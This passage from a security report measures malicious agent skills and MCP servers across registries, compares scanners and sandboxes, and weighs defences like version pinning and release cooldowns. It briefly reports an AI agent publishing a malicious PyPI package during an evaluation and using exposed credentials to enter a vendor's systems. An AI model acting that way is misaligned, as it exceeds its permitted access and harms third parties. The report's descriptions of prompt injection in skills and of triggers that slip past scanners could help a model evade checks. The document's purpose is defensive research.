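| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 58 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 39 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 51 | 25 | 0.08% |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 97 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Skills.sh | 30,789 | 11 | 7 | 0.02% |

By these figures, a skill on ClawHub was about 27 times as likely to be malicious as one on Skills.sh. The low rate on Skills.sh is from March, before the campaign with cloned Paperclip skills reached it in July 2026, so the rate could have risen later.

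ClawHub, Skills Directory and Skills.sh all say they check skills for security problems. ClawHub, for instance, combines its own checks with scans by the malware service VirusTotal. Wang and colleagues still found 262 malicious skills there that nobody had reported publicly. The registries' checks may have stopped many others, but a listing on a registry with scanning is not good evidence that a skill is safe. The platforms had not yet confirmed any of the 400 cases when the paper appeared, so the count depends on the researchers' own judgement.

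Both surveys covered Skills.rest and SkillsMP, but their rates of malicious skills differ. Liu and colleagues confirmed 0.08% of the skills they collected from Skills.rest as malicious, while Wang and colleagues confirmed 0.60%. For SkillsMP, the rates were 0.19% and 0.32%. Some of the gap may be real, because the samples differed in size and came from different months. But the methods probably explain part of it, because only Liu and colleagues required a skill to misbehave in a sandbox before they confirmed it.

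Wang and colleagues also tested the earlier survey's detection tool on 100 malicious skills that others had already reported on ClawHub, and it found nine. They then tried to retrieve the 157 skills from the first survey but could get only 57. The published version of the tool detected six of those.

This poor result may not reflect the survey's real detection rate. The researchers were comparing the tool with their own, and they acknowledge that its developers built it for a large measurement study rather than as a general detector. Many of the known ClawHub attacks also relied on documentation that sent users to a download on another website. Still, the tool found only 6 of 57 skills that its own developers had confirmed, which makes the original count hard to reproduce.

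In the second survey's benchmark of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, 95% of the skills that the tool flagged were malicious. In the registries, this fell to 65%, with 220 of the 620 flagged skills unconfirmed. A drop is normal when malicious skills are rare, because even a low false-positive rate then produces many false alarms. But the benchmark's false-positive rate of 5% would have produced about 7,500 false alarms among 150,000 skills, far more than 220. The benchmark is therefore a bad guide to how the tool behaves on a whole registry, and the tool's 92% recall on the benchmark may not hold there either.

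### Why some published rates are much higher

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and confirmed malicious payloads in 76, or 1.9%, about three times the rate Wang and colleagues found on the same registry. ClawHub was growing quickly, and attackers had uploaded hundreds of skills within a few days in early 2026, so the measured rate could depend heavily on the scan date.

In the same scan, 534 skills (13.4%) had at least one critical security issue, seven times as many as had a confirmed malicious payload. Headlines about dangerous plugins often use counts of skills with security issues, not counts of confirmed malicious ones. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, and a Cisco scanner that rated 10.7% as critical. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk* (2026), the security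 company Noma found at least one risky characteristic in a majority of widely used skills.

Even if those figures are correct, we can learn little about malware from them. The ability to delete files is risky, but it may be why the user installed the plugin. It matters if an attacker takes over the plugin or the model makes a mistake, but it isn't evidence that the publisher is malicious.

Live in the Future reports a larger count by the antivirus company ESET, which had scanned nearly 900,000 skills since March 2026 and found more than 3,000 malicious ones, or about 0.3%. This figure is second-hand, and its similarity to the 0.27% in the survey of seven registries means little without knowing what ESET counted as malicious.

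### MCP servers and the first observed version

The surveys by Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues covered only skills. The security company OX Security also included MCP servers in its *Plug and Pray* report. Between July and October 2026, it analysed 542,207 open-source components from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the report does not give the number of malicious components, so it can't be used to calculate a rate.

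OX found prompt injection or tool poisoning (harmful instructions to the model) in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged, and code that runs at installation or import in 16%. Of the skills it flagged, 26% had prompt injection or tool poisoning, none had code that runs at installation or import, and 44% had instructions telling the agent to send data out. A defender who looks only for suspicious installation scripts would miss most of the flagged servers and all of the flagged skills.

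Infosecurity Magazine also reports that 67% ran on publisher-controlled infrastructure. The figure appears to refer to MCP servers, but the article does not specify whether it covers all of them or only the flagged ones. If it covers all of them, about two thirds could have conditions in their code that no survey can detect.

According to the article, 82% were already malicious in the first version that OX observed. This percentage must refer to malicious components, since a harmless one has no malicious version, and probably to MCP servers. It contradicts the common belief that malicious plugins usually start out harmless and turn malicious after an update. For most of the malicious plugins that OX found, a defender would have had no clean version to compare with the malicious one.

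But the first version someone observes isn't necessarily the first one released. For example, postmark-mcp had 15 clean versions before it started copying emails. A company that first looked at the package a day after the malicious release, and didn't check older versions, would have put it among the 82%. The other 18% presumably turned malicious while OX was watching, so 18% is better understood as a minimum for the share that turned malicious after release. OX also watched for at most four months, and a publisher may wait longer.

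The number of malicious plugins is also a poor measure of harm. A newly published malicious plugin starts without any users, while a malicious update can reach everyone who already uses the plugin. In at least five of the eight attacks described in the previous section, including those on Cline and Microsoft's agent-framework, the harmful version followed clean ones. Those cases got attention partly because the software was already popular. Quite possibly, most malicious plugins are malicious from the start, but updates cause most of the damage.

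Updates are a bigger problem for MCP servers than for skills. Help Net Security reports that, according to Noma, skills are usually static files that users have to update by hand, while an MCP server set to use the latest version fetches any new release each time the agent loads it.

### Why conditional payloads are undercounted

Researchers are more likely to find a payload that runs readily than one that waits for a condition. Plugins with conditional payloads will therefore usually make up a smaller share of the malicious plugins researchers find than of all malicious plugins.

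Suppose there are 1,000 malicious plugins and half of them have a conditional payload. A survey that finds 80% of the unconditional ones and 10% of the conditional ones would detect 400 unconditional plugins and 50 conditional ones. The researchers would then report that 11% of malicious plugins wait for a condition, although the true share is 50%.

More generally, let c be the true share of conditional payloads, p the chance of finding a conditional one, and q the chance of finding one that fires readily. The observed share s is then

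s = cp / (cp + (1 − c)q).

Researchers would need to know the ratio q/p to calculate the true share from the observed one. The table shows how much the ratio changes the estimate if a survey reports that 10% of the malicious plugins it found were conditional.

| How much more likely the survey is to find a payload that fires readily | True share of conditional payloads |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% |
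| 2 times | 18% |
| 10 times | 53% |
| 100 times | 92% |

None of the surveys gives this ratio. It is probably high in Liu and colleagues' survey, because they confirmed only skills that did something suspicious in the sandbox. A correction based on a guess would be of little use, because any share from 10% to over 90% would fit the same observation.

The effect should be weaker for Wang and colleagues, because their tool can find a suspicious operation in a script even if its condition is never met. However, the tool does not fully determine which conditions lead to which operations, since in a skill this can depend on the instructions, the user's request and the agent's plan as well as the code. It can therefore flag a conditional payload without identifying it as conditional. The researchers sorted the 400 malicious skills by type of attack, 90% of which were data theft, but did not count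 how many waited for a condition.

Published incidents can be biased in the opposite direction, with too many conditional payloads among the well-known cases. The XZ Utils backdoor and the event-stream attack became famous partly because they were so elaborate, while a simple package that steals passwords during installation may get only a short advisory. Two of the eight attacks in the previous section were partly conditional, but with so few cases and both biases, this is very weak evidence about malicious plugins in general.

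Researchers could next examine the roughly 385 sampled skills with dormant triggers, because reviewers have already found the triggers. For each skill, researchers would need to record what happens when the condition is true and whether a harmless tool would have a reason to do it. This would give the first direct estimate of how many malicious skills the 60-second test missed because their conditions were not met.

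## What can code analysis and sandbox runs find?

Code analysis examines a plugin's files without running them, while a sandbox run executes the plugin and records what it does. Either method can find a malicious plugin before anyone has reported it, but both make mistakes. In a test on almost 8,000 agent skills, the scanners that caught nearly all the malicious ones also flagged at least 23% of the harmless ones, while the scanners with few false alarms missed most of the malware. Sandbox runs also tend to miss malicious code that runs only under certain conditions.

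### Why no checker can be right about every program

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a particular behaviour, unless all programs have the behaviour or none do. Fred Cohen made a similar argument about computer viruses in 1987.

Suppose a perfect checker existed, which always finished and always correctly answered the question "will this program ever do harm?" A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, stops without doing anything if the answer is "yes", and does harm if the answer is "no". The checker is wrong in both cases, so a perfect checker can't exist.

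This result still allows for useful checkers. A reviewer can establish that a 20-line unit converter steals nothing if it never opens a file or a network connection. A checker can catch all malicious programs by rejecting every program it cannot prove safe, but it will also reject many harmless ones. The proof explains why detectors make errors or leave some cases undecided. How often this happens depends on the detector and the plugins, so researchers have to measure it.

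### How often a test run meets the condition

Let q be the fraction of possible test runs that meet a payload's trigger condition. A single run misses the condition with probability 1 − q, and n independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one run meets it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose an email plugin copies only messages addressed to one bank, and one in 1,000 of a tester's messages is addressed to that bank. A tester who sends five messages has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a copy. The chance rises to about 63% with 1,000 messages and 95% with about 3,000.

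| Share of runs that meet the condition | 5 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |

The survey by Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times, so it was at best in the first column.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs on the same machine on the same afternoon share a date, a machine name and most settings. A tester who ran the sabotaged NuGet database packages in 2025 without changing the clock would have seen no crash, however many times they repeated the run, because the earliest trigger date was in 2027. Changing the clock, the settings and the inputs between runs is usually more useful than repeating the same run. If a payload runs at every call, q is 1 and a single run is enough, provided that the monitoring records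 the harmful action.

Random changes are unlikely to meet a very narrow condition. *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware* (Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a worm that attacks a website only at 10:06 on 9 November. That is one minute out of 525,600 in a year, so even 100,000 runs at random times would have only about a 17% chance of triggering the attack.

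### Searching for the condition itself

Brumley and colleagues instead built MineSweeper, a tool that analyses code in several steps to work out which inputs would activate hidden behaviour.

1. An analyst selects the kinds of input to examine, such as the clock or messages from the network.
2. MineSweeper runs the program with a symbol in place of each of these inputs and ordinary values for everything else.
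3. Whenever the program reaches a branch that depends on a symbol, MineSweeper records what would have to be true for each of the two paths. For the worm, the conditions along one path add up to "the day is 9, the hour is 10, the month is 11 and the minute is 6".
4. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, checks whether each path is possible and supplies values that lead to it.
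5. MineSweeper runs the program again with those values, and the analyst can watch the hidden behaviour.

The solver finds the date that triggers the worm without trying any others. MineSweeper doesn't need the source code. Brumley and colleagues report that it uncovered hidden behaviour in several real malware samples, usually in under 30 minutes, and that the same work might have taken days by hand.

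In symbolic execution, each new branch can double the number of paths to explore, so 30 independent branches could give over a billion. MineSweeper stops solving formulas that take too long and doesn't guarantee that it will explore every path. A solver also can't practically reverse the one-way function behind environment-keyed encryption, and it has no formula to solve if the condition that triggers the malicious code is on a remote server or in a skill's written instructions.

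An analyst who can see everything a program does still has to decide whether it is malicious. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a navigation app for soldiers that starts giving longer routes after a certain date. The app's permissions, network connections and use of location data are normal for a navigation app, and only the date check is odd.

Their tool therefore examines the condition more closely than the action. It treats a condition as a trigger if only very narrow circumstances satisfy it and it controls a sensitive operation. The tool analyses an Android app's code without running it. On 9,582 apps from Google's store, it had a false-positive rate of 0.38%, or about 36 apps. It detected all the malware in a separate test set and found backdoors in two apps that were supposed to be harmless. On the same task, existing detectors either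 missed 79% of the malicious apps or had a false-positive rate of 69%.

These results may be too favourable. Other researchers later rebuilt the method, applied it to more than 500,000 Android apps, and concluded that it produced too many false alarms for automatic use. The original tool also covered only conditions on time, location and text messages. An MCP server can check its tool arguments and environment variables too. Harmless plugins routinely do this, so it would be hard to decide which checks are suspicious.

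Such tools are also hard to compare. *TriggerZoo* (2022) reports that a fair comparison was impossible because nobody had a set of apps with known hidden triggers, and it introduces one made by inserting triggers into Android apps.

Two other approaches look for hidden behaviour without solving for every condition. *Identifying Behavior Dispatchers for Malware Analysis* describes a tool that searches for the code connecting a program's checks to its malicious actions. The tool found 77.4% of these pieces of code in recent malware samples. Zanero, a security researcher, presents results for Reanimator, a tool that found many malware functions that did not show up when the malware ran. The test sets included 10,238 samples of a kind of bot that receives commands through a chat network. Both tools start with programs known or suspected to be malware, so the results don't show how well they would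 pick out a malicious plugin among thousands of harmless ones.

### A benchmark with malicious and harmless skills

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, tested scanners on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The harmless ones were the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed its security screening. The malicious ones came from three sources:

- 703 were real skills, which two researchers checked by hand
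- 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners
- the other 3,214 were artificial, made by a language model that inserted known attack patterns into copies of real skills.

To verify each artificial skill, the researchers put it in an isolated container with a coding agent and gave the agent a request that matched the skill's advertised purpose. They recorded network connections, file access and new processes for up to 360 seconds. A skill passed if the logs contained a sign of the intended attack, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a second language model was at least 70% confident that the attack had occurred. A skill whose attack was purely in its instructions also passed if the agent noticed the attack and refused, so some of the verified skills did no harm in the test.

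Of 3,757 candidate skills, 85.6% passed verification. The rate was 94.5% for attacks in code but 75.8% for attacks in instructions, which depend on how the agent reacts. Two reviewers later examined 300 of the verified skills and agreed that all were malicious and correctly labelled.

The table shows each tool's recall (the share of malicious skills it flagged) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless skills it flagged). GuardDog and OSSGadget were designed to scan ordinary packages rather than skills.

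| Tool | Method | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | Rules and a language model | 98.4% | 937 | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | Rules and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 | 36.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 82 | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 | 0.1% |
| GuardDog | Rules for packages | 15.4% | 49 | 1.2% |
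| OSSGadget | Code analysis for packages | 97.3% | 3,587 | 89.7% |

High recall means little without the last column, because a tool can achieve it by flagging harmless skills along with malicious ones. OSSGadget flagged almost everything, and another tool in the study, built to detect hostile instructions in text, reached 100% recall by flagging all 7,944 skills.

Language models catch more malicious skills because they can compare a skill's instructions with its scripts and check whether the actions fit the advertised task. They also cause false alarms, because harmless skills often install helper programs, run commands or request access tokens. A rule that looks for one clearly bad sign avoids these false alarms but misses skills where each step looks reasonable.

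Attacks in instructions were harder for most tools to detect. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 96.5% of the attacks in code but 83.1% of those in instructions. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, caught 99.2% and 74.8%. Sentry's full mode still caught 97.6% of the attacks in instructions, so the paper's detailed results don't support its abstract's description of the strongest detector as collapsing on them.

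Guo and colleagues flagged a skill only when a skill scanner, a package scanner and a detector of hostile instructions all agreed. The false-positive rate fell below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%.

### Why VirusTotal does much better on real samples

VirusTotal caught 21.6% of all the malicious skills but 87.9% of the 703 real ones, so it caught only about 7% of the artificial and test-suite skills. On the real skills alone, it would rank among the best tools in the study.

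The real samples are very similar to each other. In 86.3% of them, the skill contains instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Two publisher accounts were responsible for 81% of the samples. Most of these attacks deliver a conventional malicious program, which antivirus engines are designed to recognize. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 real skills that delivered malware in this way, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials and 3 of the 18 that sent out other data.

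A second possible reason is that antivirus companies already knew about many of the real skills, which the researchers found by starting from public reports of attacks. VirusTotal could do worse on a new campaign that uses the same method.

VirusTotal's very low false-positive rate might also be an underestimate. ClawHub scans skills with VirusTotal, and the harmless skills in the benchmark had passed ClawHub's screening. If that screening removed harmless skills that VirusTotal had wrongly flagged, those errors would be missing from the count.

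The 87.9% recall figure is a better guide to the crude campaigns that were common on ClawHub, and the 21.6% figure to a wide range of possible attacks. The benchmark covers 108 combinations of attack type, behaviour and placement in roughly equal numbers, but real attackers don't spread their efforts so evenly.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The benchmark included an artificial skill only if its attack showed up within six minutes of an ordinary request. This test would normally have excluded a skill that waited for a certain date or for a production server, so the benchmark provides little evidence about payloads that run only under rare conditions. Its real samples did not have to run to be included, and some may contain such payloads. However, the researchers didn't label skills by trigger condition, so there is no separate recall figure for them.

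Scanners that read code can examine a payload without meeting the condition that triggers it, so their recall for conditional payloads could be about the same as for others. It could also be much lower if the harmful part is encrypted or on a remote server. This uncertainty matters because in the survey by Liu and colleagues, most of the unconfirmed candidates that reviewers sampled had triggers that did not fire.

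### False alarms among 100,000 skills

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed. That makes 160 malicious skills and 99,840 harmless ones. With the rates from MalSkillBench, a scan would give roughly these results.

| Tool | Malicious skills found | False alarms | Share of flagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
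| Sentry, full mode | 157 | 23,400 | 0.7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 46 | 2,050 | 2.2% |
| VirusTotal | 35 | 100 | 26% |

Sentry's scanner would miss only three malicious skills, but reviewers would have to check about 150 flagged skills for each malicious one they found. Checking everything it flags would take one person around two years at ten minutes per skill. Checking the skills VirusTotal flags would take about three working days, but 125 malicious skills would stay in the registry. A tool with Sentry's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.16% for half of the skills it flags to be malicious. That would be about 6 false alarms among the benchmark's 4,000 harmless skills, compared with 937 for Sentry's scanner.

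The calculation assumes that 0.16% is the true share of malicious skills, although the survey probably missed some. It also assumes that recall on mostly artificial attacks applies to real ones. With its 87.9% recall on real samples, VirusTotal would find about 141 of the 160. Finally, the calculation assumes that a tool flags ordinary skills as often as it flags ClawHub's most popular ones. False-alarm rates from benchmarks can be badly wrong. The scanner built by Wang and colleagues raised far fewer false alarms across seven registries than its benchmark had suggested.

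If a company reviews 50 plugins a year, Sentry's scanner would flag about 12 of them by mistake. A security team could check those by hand in exchange for the scanner's much higher recall, but a registry that blocks skills automatically needs a false-positive rate closer to VirusTotal's.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a scan of 134,934 skills from real marketplaces. A small language model first picked the five passages in each skill that most resembled instructions it would follow, and a larger model then checked only those passages. The researchers chose a stricter threshold that gave no false alarms on their calibration data. The larger model cost an estimated $34 for the whole scan, compared with about $76 for processing every skill in full.

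Two reviewers examined 359 flagged skills and confirmed 131 as malicious. Another 80 were tools for attacking or testing other systems, 27 were false alarms, and the reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121. The paper reports that 83% of the flags were correct, but this leaves out the disputed skills and the attack tools. With those included, 36% of the flagged skills were confirmed as malicious, which is still much better than the 0.7% calculated for Sentry's full mode. However, the strict threshold also made the method miss malicious skills. In a laboratory test with 21 of them, it caught only about half.

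### Checking a skill as it arrives

SkillGate, the tool from Yang and colleagues, checks a skill's text when a user installs it or when an MCP server sends it to an agent. It can catch harmful instructions that a remote server starts sending after the user has approved the server, which a single check at installation would miss. It doesn't watch what any code does, although its developers call its checks runtime detection, so it wouldn't detect a local server secretly copying emails.

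SkillGate first compares a file's text with 530 suspicious patterns. If nothing matches, it lets the file through. Otherwise, it sends only the passages around the matches to a language model, which labels the file as safe, suspicious or malicious. Depending on the label and the model's confidence, SkillGate allows the file, warns the user, holds the file for review or blocks it. A check took 0.8 seconds on average.

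Yang and colleagues tested it on 150 handmade malicious skills and 1,500 real harmless ones. The patterns alone matched 90% of the malicious files and 27.1% of the harmless ones. Adding the language model lowered recall to 76.9% and the false-positive rate to 1.13%. At these rates, a scan of the registry with 100,000 skills would find about 123 of the 160 malicious ones and raise about 1,130 false alarms.

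SkillGate looks like a good compromise between Sentry's scanner and VirusTotal. However, the handmade attacks may be easier or harder to detect than real ones, and Yang and colleagues exclude attackers who study the tool and adapt to it.

Results from different tests can also vary enormously for the same product. Three studies tested Cisco's scanner.

| Study | Malicious skills | Recall | Harmless skills flagged |
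|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 3,944 | 92.7% | 1,465 of 4,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | 150 | 18.0% | 11 of 1,500 |
| Etteib and colleagues | 65 | 15.4% | 0 of 13 |

Sensitivity settings probably explain much of the gap between the results of Guo and colleagues and those of Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues counted only findings that the scanner rated critical, which reduced both recall and false alarms. The choice of language model doesn't explain the gap, because both groups ran the scanner with GPT-5.4-mini. Etteib and colleagues drew the 65 malicious skills in their comparison from those their own study had flagged, which gave their method an advantage. A buyer can learn little from a vendor's recall figure without the false-positive rate at the same setting and a description of the test samples.

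### Comparing a plugin with its earlier version

A clean earlier version gives a tester something to compare an update with. For an email plugin, the comparison could go like this:

1. Run the old version in a sandbox with a set of test messages, and record every recipient, network connection and opened file.
2. Run the new version with the same messages and settings.
3. List everything that only the new version did, and check whether the release notes or the plugin's purpose explain it.

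With postmark-mcp, one test message would have been enough, and a change in behaviour is in fact how Koi found the package.

Zanero describes a research tool called Beagle that does something similar with known malware. It lets the malware update itself, runs each version in a monitored environment and identifies which code changes caused the new behaviour. This helps track how malware develops, but it doesn't show how well the method would detect the first malicious update to a harmless plugin. There seem to be no published recall or false-positive rates for that task.

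False alarms are likely because legitimate updates also add connections and file access. The method also needs a clean version to start from, and OX Security never saw one for most of the malicious components it tracked.

Like any other sandbox run, a comparison of two versions' behaviour misses malicious code if neither run meets the trigger condition. Comparing the code as well helps, because the added lines are visible even when they do nothing in the test. The comparison has to cover the published package and its dependencies, since the public source code of flatmap-stream didn't contain the malicious addition. For a remote server, the user can compare only the responses, which may not change.

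### Running MCP servers with marked data

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests MCP servers by planting unique marker values in environment variables, files and tool arguments. It then runs the server, calls some of its tools and searches the results for the markers. If a marker from an environment variable appears in a result, the server has passed private data to the language model.

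In a controlled test with 30 small programs, the tool found 16 of 18 expected problems and raised no false alarms on the 12 harmless programs. The two it missed were in programs that imitated malware contacting its operator, and the tool found no trace of this in their output.

The tool doesn't fully track network traffic, though it can record blocked connections if the tester adds suitable monitoring. This is a serious limitation because a malicious plugin usually sends data to its author, as postmark-mcp did, while the tool mainly looks for data that reaches the model.

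Getting real servers to run was difficult. Tan and colleagues found a way to try running 91 of 100 popular code repositories related to MCP, but only 35 completed a basic test. Most of the others failed while building or starting. A server may need particular software, accounts or settings, so running it in a sandbox may be impossible without manual setup. The researchers then tested the 35 more thoroughly. They could run 33 again, and markers appeared in the results of 12. These 12 aren't necessarily malicious or even vulnerable, since a tool for inspecting settings is supposed to return them. A server with no markers in its results may still be unsafe, because the researchers made only a limited number of calls and avoided tools that looked destructive.

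They also compared the 33 servers' descriptions with their behavior. Four showed network activity that their descriptions did not suggest. One of these, a tool for desktop settings, tried to contact an outside website related to browser support. Such a mismatch may just come from a poor description, but it gives a reviewer a specific question to ask the publisher.

### A scanner that exposed credentials

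Running an unknown plugin can also put the tester at risk. SC Media (2026) reports that an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI during an evaluation. The agent had found set-up instructions that named a package that didn't exist. The malicious package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

One of the programs that installed it was a security scanner. This exposed credentials that the agent used to get into a security vendor's systems.

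A machine that tests plugins should contain no working passwords or keys. Liu and colleagues used fake access keys, which protected their real accounts and made theft easy to recognize. The machine still needs to be isolated, because fake keys don't stop a program from attacking other machines on the network. Tan and colleagues recommend an additional sandbox, such as a Docker container, when their tool runs an unmodified MCP server, because that mode doesn't isolate the server.

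## What limits the harm when a scan finds nothing?

A company can limit the harm from a malicious plugin without recognizing the code as malicious. A seven-day delay on new releases would have kept out Cline's unauthorized version, which was the latest release for only about eight hours. A rule on who may receive an email would have caught postmark-mcp's hidden copies from the first message. Neither control would have stopped the other attack. Researchers have measured how well some pre-installation controls work, but the advice on restricting plugins while they run comes mostly from experts and vendors.

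### Pinning versions and hashes

A developer can request a package with a floating request, which accepts a range of versions, or a pinned request, which names a single version. In npm, for example, "^1.2.0" means any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, and npm installs the newest one. A developer who had pinned postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would have stayed on a clean version, while one who had requested "^1.0.0" would have received the malicious 1.0.16 at the next installation.

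A developer can also pin the file's hash, so that the package manager rejects any file that doesn't match. This is stricter than pinning the version, because a version number doesn't always identify one file. Some copies of Rank Math SEO PRO 3.0.123 contained malware and others didn't. PyPI lets publishers add files to an existing release, though now only until the release is 14 days old.

Pinning a plugin to one version helps only if that version is clean. Pinning keeps a malicious version in place, and it doesn't help if the plugin was malicious from its first release. It also blocks security fixes until somebody updates the pin.

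A pin also covers only the package it names, and that package may have floating dependencies of its own. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, simulated how the dependencies of many npm projects would have changed over 12 months with and without pins. Pinning direct dependencies left projects with more outdated and vulnerable packages. It also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies. These projects made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the data.

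He et al. attribute this to the way npm chooses versions. npm tries to let components share one copy of a package but can install several versions side by side. Pinning a package to one version can prevent sharing, so the project may end up with more packages, many of which can still update automatically.

A lock file fixes the versions of indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. But a package can't pass its lock file on to projects that use it as a dependency, so a user may get different versions from the ones the publisher of an MCP server tested. A company can create a small project that contains only the server and a lock file, and start the server from there. Regenerating the lock file pulls in new releases, so the company should review the changes as it would for any other update.

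He et al. also simulated pinning across all of npm. If 100 carefully chosen packages pinned their dependencies, a malicious update would spread almost 30% less on average. The reduction could reach 75% if npm were changed to let packages pass on all their pinned versions.

Skills also need to pin their dependencies to specific versions. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a skill's script named a dependency without a version. At the time of review, the dependency was harmless or didn't exist. If an attacker later published a malicious version, the next run would fetch it without any change to the skill's files. According to the paper, pinning and lock files would prevent this with almost no effort from the skill's author. A reviewer can therefore reject any skill with an unpinned dependency, even if everything it currently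 installs is clean.

### Pinning tool descriptions

An AI application can detect changes to the text that an MCP server shows to the model. When the user approves a server, the application stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema. It recomputes the hashes at every connection and asks for new approval if one has changed. Gaire and colleagues discuss the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, a proposal to protect tool definitions with cryptographic signatures.

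This control would catch a server that adds new instructions to a description after approval. It would miss a change in behaviour that leaves the description the same, which is what happened with postmark-mcp, according to Koi. A signature wouldn't have helped either, because the malicious developer could have signed the definitions himself.

### Waiting before installing a new release

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes a package manager ignore releases younger than a set age. The delay is meant to give others time to find the malware and the registry time to remove it. Seven package managers, including npm and pip, added or extended such a setting between September 2025 and February 2026, according to a list by the software developer Willison (2026).

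Let d be the time between a malicious release and the first public warning or removal, and w the waiting period. A user who installs every release as soon as the rule allows it is exposed for

max(0, d − w).

Rizwan reports that Cline 2.3.0 was published at 3:26 in the morning and the corrected version at 11:23, about eight hours later. Waiting even one day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid version 2.3.0.

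A seven-day wait before installing new releases would have been slightly too short for postmark-mcp. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025, so the wait would have ended on 24 September, a day before Koi's public warning. It would have shortened the exposure to about a day, and a 14-day wait would have prevented it.

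| Malicious release | Time until warning or removal | Exposure left after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | None |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | About 8 days | About 1 day |
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | About 3 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| XZ Utils 5.6.0 | 34 days | 27 days |
| event-stream 3.3.6 | 78 days | 71 days |
| Sabotaged .NET packages | 10 months to almost 3 years | Almost all of it |

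The skills.sh row is hypothetical because package manager settings apply to packages, not skills. The harm from the remaining exposure also depends on the payload. Fewer days with postmark-mcp would have meant fewer copied emails, but a program that steals every password when it first runs needs only one installation. A waiting period does not protect against a payload that nobody finds before the period ends, and conditional payloads are especially likely to stay undetected that long.

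Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested whether waiting before installing new releases would have blocked 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026. Half of the releases were online for no more than 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The attacks came from public write-ups, and all involved stolen credentials for existing packages. People watch such packages closely, so the results are probably too optimistic for a little-known MCP server whose own publisher adds the harmful code.

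Since version 11, the JavaScript package manager pnpm has had a one-day waiting period for new releases by default. This default is not strict, because pnpm installs a younger release if no suitable version is old enough. It would therefore install a brand-new package on the day it was published. Santos-Grueiro recommends setting the waiting period explicitly, which makes it strict in recent versions of pnpm.

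Since July 2026, GitHub's update tool Dependabot has by default waited three days before proposing a routine update, though it still proposes security updates immediately. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* bases the delay on a review of 21 widely reported attacks, in which many of the malicious releases disappeared within hours. GitHub says the delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

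Many developers who set the period themselves choose a longer one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories up to April 2026, before the default changed, and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown. About 64% of the general delays still in use were seven days. The study did not measure whether the delays prevented any attacks.

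There is little evidence on how much waiting periods for new releases disrupt work. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, reports that one company's seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first 12 days, about six a day. The ones he checked were ordinary releases of popular tools. The count covers only one company and doesn't show how much work the delays held up.

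Some developers object to waiting periods in principle. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson argues that they work only because other people install the malware first and suffer the consequences. insanitybit (2025) criticizes a related claim by an advocate of waiting periods, who counted ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. If everybody waited a week, attacks might take longer to discover.

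The strength of this objection depends on who finds the malware. Automated monitoring flagged both Cline 2.3.0 and postmark-mcp. This monitoring doesn't depend on victims, so it would work equally well if everyone waited. But Freund discovered the XZ Utils backdoor because it was running on his own machine. Waiting by everyone would probably still stop many simple attacks, but it could delay the discovery of those that scanners miss.

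### Checking how a release was published

Trusted publishing lets a project release packages without storing a long-lived password or token. On npm, it works like this:

1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which automated workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token that names both.
3. npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
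4. The release can carry a provenance attestation that names the repository and workflow.

An attacker then has no long-lived token to steal, if the project has disabled its old ones. Cline switched its npm publishing to this method after the attack. Plate, quoted in The Hacker News, advises maintainers to also turn off publishing with traditional tokens and users to watch for attestations that suddenly disappear.

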